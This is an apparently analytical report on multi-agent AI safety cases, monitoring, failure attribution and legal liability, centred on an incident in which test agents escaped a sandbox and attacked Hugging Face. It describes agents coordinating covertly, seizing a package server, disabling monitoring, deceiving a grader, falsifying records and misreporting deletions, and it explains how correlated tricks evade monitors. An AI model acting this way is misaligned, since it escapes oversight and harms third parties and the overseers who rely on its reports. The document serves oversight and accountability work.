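Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a rare public example of a developer setting out its whole argument. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. The part on misalignment has eight main claims.

Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive if it appears across such a wide range of inputs that training or testing would probably reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For example, a model might behave well for months and then become harmful after reading a particular file.

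For each type of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as the product of three quantities: the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning as a rule of thumb: a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not good enough.

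Anthropic also expects to catch most serious attempts inside the company. It reasons that a harmful model would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic is monitoring, and that the monitoring would detect at least one, which staff would then deal with. Much of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight secretly. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

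Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful and thinks its assessment of present risk is broadly reasonable. But he believes it underestimates the chance that a very large number of agents will fail together where the damage would be greatest. He says agents might pass a harmful idea to one another, or many might meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as the single repository where a developer keeps most of its code. He expects many of Anthropic's arguments to weaken as models improve and developers train them more often in groups.

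Suppose 1,000 agents work in one repository, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning harmful on any given day. If they fail independently, one agent turns harmful about every ten days, and a hundred almost never do so on the same day. If a common trigger sets them all off, all 1,000 turn harmful on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. Both cases average 0.1 harmful agents a day, but the damage could be very different, because 1,000 agents acting together may be able to do things that they could not do separately.

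Anthropic's formula can account for this in principle because it includes the expected harm. But the harm one agent does then depends on what the others are doing, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. Even without this complication, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he does not know how to add up the expected harm from individual computations.

Correlated failure can make the problem easier or harder for Anthropic to catch. Hundreds of misbehaving agents leave more traces than one. But suppose a monitor catches 5% of harmful actions. If each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, the monitor will catch at least one of 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. If the agents all copy one trick, and the monitor can detect only one trick in 20, the chance of catching any of them is 5%, however often they try.

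Human oversight can also be too slow. Anthropic checks much of its internal use after the fact, and Mowshowitz reports that its researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. A filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 before the records reach them, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the genuine cases. When the agents with the shared notepad stopped working, a human supervisor took three days to notice the slow progress and find out. OpenAI's agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than a day.

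Anthropic has considered this danger. Its April risk report had a section on what limits the spread of context-dependent misalignment, and its August report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. But outside scrutiny has been light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing. They could check whether the argument made sense, but not whether the monitoring worked as described.

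Anderson does not estimate how likely a widespread failure is, so the overall rating of "low" could still be right. But his objection shows that Anthropic needs separate evidence about how failures spread, and the company's own notepad episode suggests that they can spread.

### Assurance for robot swarms

Roboticists have worked on a version of this problem for about two decades. In a robot swarm, each robot follows a few simple rules, and useful group behaviour, such as moving in formation, comes from how the robots respond to one another. Engineers do not program that behaviour directly, so they cannot check it by inspecting one robot.

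In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield found that, in the worst case, a robot swarm's reliability fell quickly as it grew, contrary to the common belief that swarms are reliable because they have robots to spare. Their robots had to stay together while moving towards a beacon. A robot that failed completely was merely an obstacle, but one whose motors failed while its signals kept working did more damage, because the others still treated it as a member and held back to stay near it. The equivalent among language-model agents might be one that has gone wrong but keeps posting plausible messages, so testers should include such agents as well as ones that crash.

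In *AERoS* (2023), Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues set out a process for assuring the behaviour that emerges in a swarm. Their example is a group of robots that stores and fetches coats at a public event. The designers write safety requirements for the whole swarm, such as a limit on collisions. They then develop the robots' behaviour, check it against those requirements and plan how to monitor it in use. Each stage supplies part of the safety case.

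Researchers can sometimes check every possible state of a swarm, but only if the swarm is tiny. A robot on a grid of 100 squares, facing one of four directions, has 400 possible states. If robots can share a square, three of them have 64 million combined states, and ten have about 10^26.

Language-model agents are much harder to cover than a robot swarm. A coat-carrying robot has a small set of behaviours, and its signals have fixed meanings. It cannot write itself a new tool or persuade another robot to give up its job. Roboticists can also specify fairly precisely what the swarm should do, whereas people use language-model agents partly because they cannot specify every step. The most useful practice to borrow from robotics is probably writing requirements for the group. Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline and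 deliberate attacks, because no method is valid enough alone.

### Safety without a complete list of failures

Anthropic bases its analysis on eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but objects that safeguards designed around eight known dangers are poor evidence of protection against an unexpected one.

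A developer can ask what the group could reach if an attacker controlled every agent and every service the agents share. The answer doesn't depend on predicting why the agents would misbehave. OpenAI has removed the package server from the environment where the attack began. It is also putting risky code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, and is designing those controls so that the code cannot change them.

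Agents that do useful work in the outside world need some access to it, but the developer can limit what they can do in total. If the agents in a purchasing system share a $10,000 budget that they cannot change, they cannot spend more than that, however they cooperate. A limit of $100 per agent does not cap total spending if agents can start new copies of themselves.

The safeguards should also be independent of one another. A reviewer can check this by looking, for each pair, for a single event that would defeat both. At OpenAI, control of the package server was such an event. Complete independence is difficult to prove, since two security products may contain the same faulty component, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. But a reviewer can still notice that two safeguards use the same login without having a complete list of attacks.

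Evidence from monitoring should be able to overturn the safety case. For each assumption, the developer can write down in advance what would show it to be false and who must then stop the system. If a case assumes that separate runs cannot communicate, one message between them is enough to suspend the case, even a message as harmless as the agents' first request for a missing file in May. The ten principles in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include assurance during operation and the ability to interrupt agents. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond to alerts.

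A safety case can also go out of date when the system changes. More agents, a new model or an extra tool can each create a channel that the original evidence did not cover. OpenAI now says establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Most changes will be harmless, and redoing the whole case every time would be slow, so developers need a record of which evidence depends on which part of the system.

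New information can weaken a safety case even when the system it covers has not changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought, and corrected a risk report it had published in February.

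A safety case for a group of agents is easiest to make when one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise where their control ends. A company whose agents deal with agents it doesn't control cannot gather the evidence for a safety case about the whole group. It can make the narrower claim that its own agents will stay within certain limits however the others behave.

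Even a single developer may depend on others to keep its assumptions true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after the incidents on partners' systems, the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic would still need to check its partners' machines, since it had wrongly believed that the earlier tests were offline.

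## Tracing harm to an agent and a person

When a safety case fails and a group of agents does harm, people can't judge fault or divide the loss fairly until they know what happened, which agents' acts made a difference, and which person or organisation is behind those agents. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, a camera may show exactly what a car did in a hit-and-run but not its number plate.

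### Reconstructing the events

Conditions for investigating the attack on Hugging Face were unusually good. One company held nearly all the records and cooperated, and people could read the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt and the two METR staff members still used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits in six days, or about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person needs about 50 hours to read one million, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, Sol's summary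 did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was itself one of the two models behind the attack. The investigators never caught it lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

Incomplete records also made tracing harder. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check this selection, they picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the attack.

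OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, and the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the group's projects, was the name of an agent, usually the main coordinator. They might have published that mistake if they had stopped after the second visit.

The transcripts did not show when each action took place. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent checked the clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours. Errors like this matter when two agents make the same discovery and someone needs to know which agent made it first.

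Some records had also disappeared when computing environments restarted. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. In one of the falsified transcripts, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". That fake was obvious, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find.

Most incidents will involve far fewer agents and cost much less to reconstruct. A $400,000 investigation might be worthwhile for the farmers' cooperative that lost $9 million, but it would make no sense for the contractor with the wrong ticket to Sydney.

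### When no single agent was decisive

Even a complete record does not show which acts caused the harm. The obvious test, whether the harm would have happened without a particular act, fails when more people contribute than were needed to cause it. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote changed the result, yet the voters clearly caused it.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a measure for such cases. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the act to become decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, nobody else has to switch, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

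Suppose 700 interchangeable agents join an attack that needs only ten. One agent's participation becomes decisive only if 690 others stay out, so its degree of responsibility is 1/691, or about 0.14%. The company that launched the agents still has a degree of 1. Launching them was a separate act, and none of the 700 would have attacked without it, so the launch is decisive without any other change and *k* is 0.

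Adding up the agents' degrees of responsibility would not give the right answer either. They total just over 1 here, but if the attack had needed all 700 agents, each would have a degree of 1 and the total would be 700. As Halpern writes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the measure "does not act like probability at all". It can't be used to divide a bill, because six voters with a degree of 1 would each owe the full amount.

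It does show that one decisive act doesn't excuse another. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if OpenAI had given each agent its own package server, or if it had not restarted the test on 7 July. If so, both decisions have a degree of 1, even if different people made them. But a company's degree can shrink when other companies do the same. If 70 companies had each launched ten of the 700 agents, any one company's agents could have carried out the attack alone, so each company's degree would be 1/70.

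Real agents are not interchangeable. If only one agent could have worked out how to get private data off Hugging Face's server in July, its discovery was decisive. If another was about to make the same discovery, the case resembles one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

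To find out which description fits, someone would have to run the group again many times without that agent. The investigators couldn't do this without access to the research model.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew or, in legal arguments, should have known. They measure blame by averaging a person's degree of responsibility over the possibilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none knows who has the only loaded rifle. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

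Suppose a manager should have put the chance of her agents attacking an outside company at 1% before the alert in June and 20% after it. If she launches the agents and they attack, her degree of responsibility is 1 whenever she launched them, but her degree of blame is 0.01 if she did so before the alert and 0.2 if she did so after. These numbers don't measure how bad the harm is. They also leave out her intentions and what else she could have done, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgement.

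### Automated searches for the culprit

When a group of agents fails at a task, developers want to know which agent to fix, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if the task would have succeeded had the error been corrected and the later steps followed from the correction. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

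Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the decisive errors, and each was initially unsure about 15–30% of the cases. At best, automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Newer methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows the error through the map. In one log, a browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent had the right information but overlooked the film in tenth place and included the eleventh, which led to a wrong answer at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

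*ASCon* (2026) trains a specialised model for the job and tests it on coding, maths and other agent tasks. The table shows how often each method was right. The tests differ, so only the two Who&When rows are roughly comparable.

| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
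| Deng and colleagues, Who&When Pro sample | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| *ASCon*, main test | 81.6% | 63.9% |

Who&When Pro is probably easier because of how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure, but real failures are often messier. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run in the original benchmark may contain poor steps besides the one the experts marked.

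Longer records also make the exact step harder to find. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked recent models to find the error. Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of logs that averaged nine steps, but in only 35.7% of logs that averaged 29. It named the right agent more often in the longer logs (82.1% against 66.7%). This is possible because one agent can take many steps, so a guess at the wrong step may still identify the right agent.

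Part of the difficulty may be that models' answers leave out information present in their internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model, and the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs. The model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

Developers can already use these methods to decide where to look first. The results are much weaker as evidence against a particular company, since even Deng and colleagues' method identified the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When cases. The benchmark's agents also took turns, whereas OpenAI's acted simultaneously.

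A more basic problem is that the search assumes a decisive error exists. If 700 agents join an attack that needs ten, correcting any one of them would not stop the attack. Choosing the earliest error also works better for deciding what to fix than for deciding who is accountable. In the grain sale, the search might stop at company A's missing unit and never reach company C, which was best placed to catch the mistake.

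### Identity, logs and records of delegation

Investigators need to know which organisation an agent belonged to. Shapira and colleagues warn against mistaking the identity an agent or person displays for verified authority. OpenAI's agents shared a login, which could show that a message came from inside the company's tests but not which agent wrote it.

The signatures some agents invented on 13 July were a partial solution. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. Valid signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key. But nobody had checked who held each key, so an impostor could have claimed another agent's name by publishing a key first. A reliable scheme needs a trusted outsider, such as the developer or a certificate service, to confirm who holds each key.

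An agent's identity alone can lead an investigator to the wrong person. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls it, from the provider of its model and from anyone else who talks to it. When their agent Ash tried to get another agent to shut down, a verified identity would have led to Ash's owner, but a different researcher had written the rule that prompted the attempt. To find that out, an investigator would need a log of the instructions Ash received and who sent them.

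Anita Srinivasan, who writes about AI liability, wants regulators to require a log whenever one agent hands work to another. It would record which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the grain sale, such a log would quickly show that company A's agent received the unit but left it out of the message it sent on.

A log should record what the computer did, because an agent's own report may be false. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, some agents claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The log must also be stored where the agents cannot change it. The agents in that study could rewrite their own operating instructions, so a later copy would not necessarily show which instructions an agent was following at the time.

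A delegation record shows who authorised an agent to act, for what purpose, within what limits and until when. It should also show whether the agent could pass its authority on. For the purchasing agent that overspent, such a record would show that a manager had lowered the limit before the agent closed the deal. Without it, an investigator would see the original $20,000 limit and a purchase within it, and might conclude that the agent had done what the company wanted.

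These records work best for arrangements that somebody designed. OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names, so a log of official handoffs would not have included those messages. Many of the assignments on the board led back to an agent that no person had put in charge. In a case like that, the chain of instructions between agents never leads to a person, so investigators have to ask who launched the agents and connected them to the server.

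### Agents from several companies

Once OpenAI had admitted its role, Hugging Face could tell whom to ask for compensation without knowing which of the 700 agents had done what. When the agents belong to different companies, which company pays can depend on which agent caused the harm. A method that identifies the wrong agent may then lead to the wrong company paying.

The evidence is also harder to collect. Srinivasan notes that a company may not know which other companies' agents acted on its behalf. The companies' logs may use different formats, their clocks may not be synchronized, and some companies may refuse to share their logs. If a task passes through five companies and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping a usable record, the chance that all five do is only 59%. No single company can rerun the whole group of agents, either.

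Common standards would help trace harm. According to Srinivasan, the US standards agency NIST has made agent identity a priority, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a common way to record agents' actions. Google's A2A protocol already lets agents from different companies communicate. She argues that all that is missing is a law requiring companies to use tools like these.

Companies might resist sharing full logs, which can contain customers' data and trade secrets. They could instead exchange a signed receipt for each message. The receipt would contain a hash, a short code that is computed from the message and changes if anyone alters the message. In a dispute, either company could produce the original message and prove that the other had received it.

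A receipt would not show whether the receiving agent understood the message. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes agents looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. When Guo and colleagues added checks on how agents used what they received, the share of errors traced to the right step rose by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Using only information about which steps were connected gave mixed results. Investigators would therefore need records from inside each company as well as the messages between companies.

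Identifying the responsible company does not show which people made the important decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July. If an executive signs off on each run before launch, the record of that approval should include what the executive knew about earlier problems. This record will remain useful even if nobody can later work out what each agent did.

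## What the law does with unforeseen harm

A record of what an executive knew before a launch could also decide a lawsuit. Courts rarely expect a company to have predicted the exact harm, but the foresight they require depends on the kind of claim, and some claims require none.

### Negligence

In California, people and companies must pay for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm.

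The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but not its details. In 1974, a car left a busy road near Los Angeles and hit a phone booth. Charles Bigbee, who was inside, saw the car coming but couldn't get out because the door jammed. The phone company argued that nobody could have foreseen such an accident. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a jury might reasonably disagree, because the booth stood close to the traffic and a car had already hit an earlier booth in the same spot.

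Courts can define the kind of harm narrowly, though. In a 1964 English case, a factory cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the cover reacted with the heat and the vat erupted a minute or two later, burning a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and did not hold the employer liable. OpenAI could argue that one agent misusing a server is foreseeable, but that hundreds organising an attack is a different kind of harm. The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody at the factory knew that the cover could react, while OpenAI's staff had already seen agents exchanging messages and breaking into systems.

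Going ahead despite a foreseeable risk is not always careless. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose separate servers cost $500,000 and an attack would do $10 million of damage. If a company should estimate the chance of an attack at 1%, the expected loss is $100,000, and it can reasonably decide not to buy the servers. If an alert raises that estimate to 20%, the expected loss is $2 million, and it should buy them. Juries do not usually do this calculation, but it shows why the alert in June could matter more in court than published research on swarms.

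When several companies' agents are involved, the victim may not be able to prove whose agent caused the harm. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1948, after two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and a pellet hit his eye. He could not tell which of them had fired it, so the court required each hunter to prove that he had not. Neither could, so both were liable. The same approach could work against companies that had all been careless, but not against an owner whom nobody can find.

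Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for the income they lost when residents moved out. California's supreme court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The farmers' cooperative that sold its grain too cheaply would have the same difficulty suing companies B and C, with which it had no contract. Hugging Face has a better argument because the agents entered its computers, though a court might not treat copied data as damaged property.

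Laws against hacking fit the case badly. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, says the attack would probably be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out. But that law punishes intentional break-ins, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended one.

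### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued for negligence in California cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI acted on its own. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, bars any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban on the autonomy defence "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents chose the target themselves. But it could use many of the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to organise. Judges will have to distinguish between using autonomy as an excuse and using it to explain why the harm was hard to foresee. AB 316 also creates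 no new right to compensation, so the victim still has to prove carelessness or find another legal ground.

When several companies are involved, each can still blame the others. Srinivasan explains why three older doctrines might not settle who should pay:

- Manufacturers can be liable for the components they build into a product, but a company whose agent picks other companies' agents while it works never chose those components.
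- Employers are liable for what employees do within their jobs. Applied to agents, this rule needs a principal who authorised the act, and it may be impossible to find one after several agents have passed the work along.
- Companies that jointly cause harm can share liability, but a court needs records of what passed between their agents to work out what each contributed.

She wants regulators to require logs of every handoff and an identity standard that links each agent to its developer. She also asks legislators to say how liability should be divided when agents from different developers combine without a human's approval, and suggests three possible rules.

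Under joint and several liability, the cooperative could collect its $9 million from any one of the companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares. California already applies this rule to economic losses when several parties are at fault for the same harm, so the change would matter most where fault is hard to prove. Under proportional fault, each company would owe only its share, and the cooperative would bear the share of any company that went bankrupt.

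Srinivasan's remaining option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. In the grain sale, that would be company A, whose agent passed the price on. This rule is probably the most useful to victims because they would know whom to sue, and it would give A a reason to keep good records. But the rule only works if there is an orchestrator. On OpenAI's message board, agents became coordinators without anyone choosing them, and a swarm of shopping agents that all respond to the same price has no coordinator.

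### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of negligence. California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and proving any one of these is enough.

A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If he proves these assurances were misleading, he does not have to show that anyone foresaw a swarm. OpenAI could reply that its statements were too general to mislead anyone, so their exact wording will matter a great deal.

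The public nuisance provisions that Bonta cites concern interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, according to Xinhua. The attack, however, hit one company, and Hugging Face says that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Bonta therefore points to harm that could follow, and *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports his fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

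Judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a verdict against three paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state did not have to show whose paint was in which house. That would help a plaintiff suing several companies whose agents did harm together, but the plaintiff would have to prove actual knowledge, which is a stricter test than negligence. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI might cite that ruling, although California's complaint concerns how the company runs tests, not a product it sold.

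A nuisance order addresses ongoing danger, so evidence from after July matters more to it than to foreseeability. OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring helps Bonta, but OpenAI can argue that its new safeguards leave less to fix.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations, and he wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to each pay up to $2,500 per violation. The combined penalties could reach $400,000 if a judge counts each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $88 million if the judge counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire reports from the complaint. None of this money would automatically go to Hugging Face, so a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models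 might be more important.

The court had not ruled by early December. Other states are also investigating. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it broke the state's consumer protection laws. Alabama had earlier joined other states in demanding that OpenAI stop such tests until it showed that it could control them.

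### Harm from a defective product

Product liability is strict, so victims must prove only a defect and the harm it caused. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules for software. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service from that date. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the new directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

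A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products likely to be connected to it. Suppose one company's agent runs the heating in a house and another's manages the battery. Each passes its own tests, but together they switch the battery on and off until it catches fire. If the manufacturers could have expected people to connect the two agents, a court might find one or both defective even though neither would have started a fire alone.

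If both manufacturers are liable, the homeowner can collect the full amount from either. The directive also makes it easier to prove what happened. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

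A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The EU's highest court ruled in 1997 that the most advanced knowledge counts if it is accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court described a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues was much more accessible than such a study.

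In 1995, Germany's highest civil court ruled on the case of a girl injured by an exploding bottle of mineral water. The manufacturer could not have detected the fault in that bottle, but it knew that bottles could have such faults, so the court did not allow the defence. By this reasoning, a developer that knows agents can form hidden channels could not use the defence, even if it had no way to tell which group would form one. The defence would help only if the type of defect was undiscoverable. Discoveries made after release may count too, because the directive also refers to knowledge available while the manufacturer still controls the product, and developers can update most agents remotely.

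Countries can keep existing rules that remove this defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg had removed the defence completely under the 1985 directive, so the same undiscoverable defect could lead to compensation in one country and not in another.

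However, the directive probably would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had applied in July. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, or the loss or corruption of personal data files. It does not cover copying someone's data without destroying it.

Many internal tests also seem to be outside the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it to others in the EU. Putting it into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, which can include using a product the company made for itself. A model OpenAI tested only on computers in the United States would meet neither definition, but a company that ran an unreleased model on servers in Ireland would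 have a weaker case. The directive does not mention internal testing, so courts would have to decide whether a test counts as use. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exclude than the research model because it was already available to the public.

American courts also impose strict liability for defective products. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit from June whose ten counts include strict liability and negligence. That case concerns a product that millions of people use, so strict product liability fits it more naturally than it fits an attack by models under test.

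### California's frontier AI law

Safety laws can require precautions before anyone is hurt. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

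The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, without permission;
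- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and no one has suggested that it did $1 billion of damage, so any duty to report it would have to come from the law's clause on deception. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reports that it does. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, or that their deception did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the attack, although the clause on deception leaves some doubt.

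Reporting the attack within 15 days would have changed little, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. A duty to report near misses might have been more useful. In June, staff had found agents in control of the package server, but no one outside the company was known to have been hurt. A report at that point could have brought in someone who understood what the messages meant, but only if the state had people able to recognise the danger.

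Thresholds based on a single incident also work poorly for groups of agents. If 2,000 agents each do $1 million of damage to a different company, the total is $2 billion. A court could treat this as one incident because the agents shared a plan, or as 2,000 incidents that are each far too small to meet the threshold.

The duty to follow a published plan is more promising, because the plan must cover risks from models that a developer uses internally, including models that get around oversight. Developers also must not make materially misleading statements about whether they comply. If OpenAI lacked the monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, it may have broken this law, and Bonta could use the breach as evidence of an unlawful business practice. But developers write their own plans, and a plan that leaves out interactions between agents gives the state little to enforce.

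According to the California State Senate, the attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but thinks there is more work to do. OpenAI and Anthropic support a broader federal bill, which is still before Congress.

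### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers, such as threats to public safety, that are already occurring or reasonably foreseeable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers.

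Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had begun to use these powers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked them about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions followed the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents in which a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations.

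Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's research model seems to fit the exemption well, since the company did not plan to release it and meant to test it in isolation. GPT-5.6 Sol fits less well because it was already a public product. The Commission might also argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once agents reached Hugging Face. That would stretch the exception for real-world testing, which seems intended for trials that developers deliberately run outside the laboratory.

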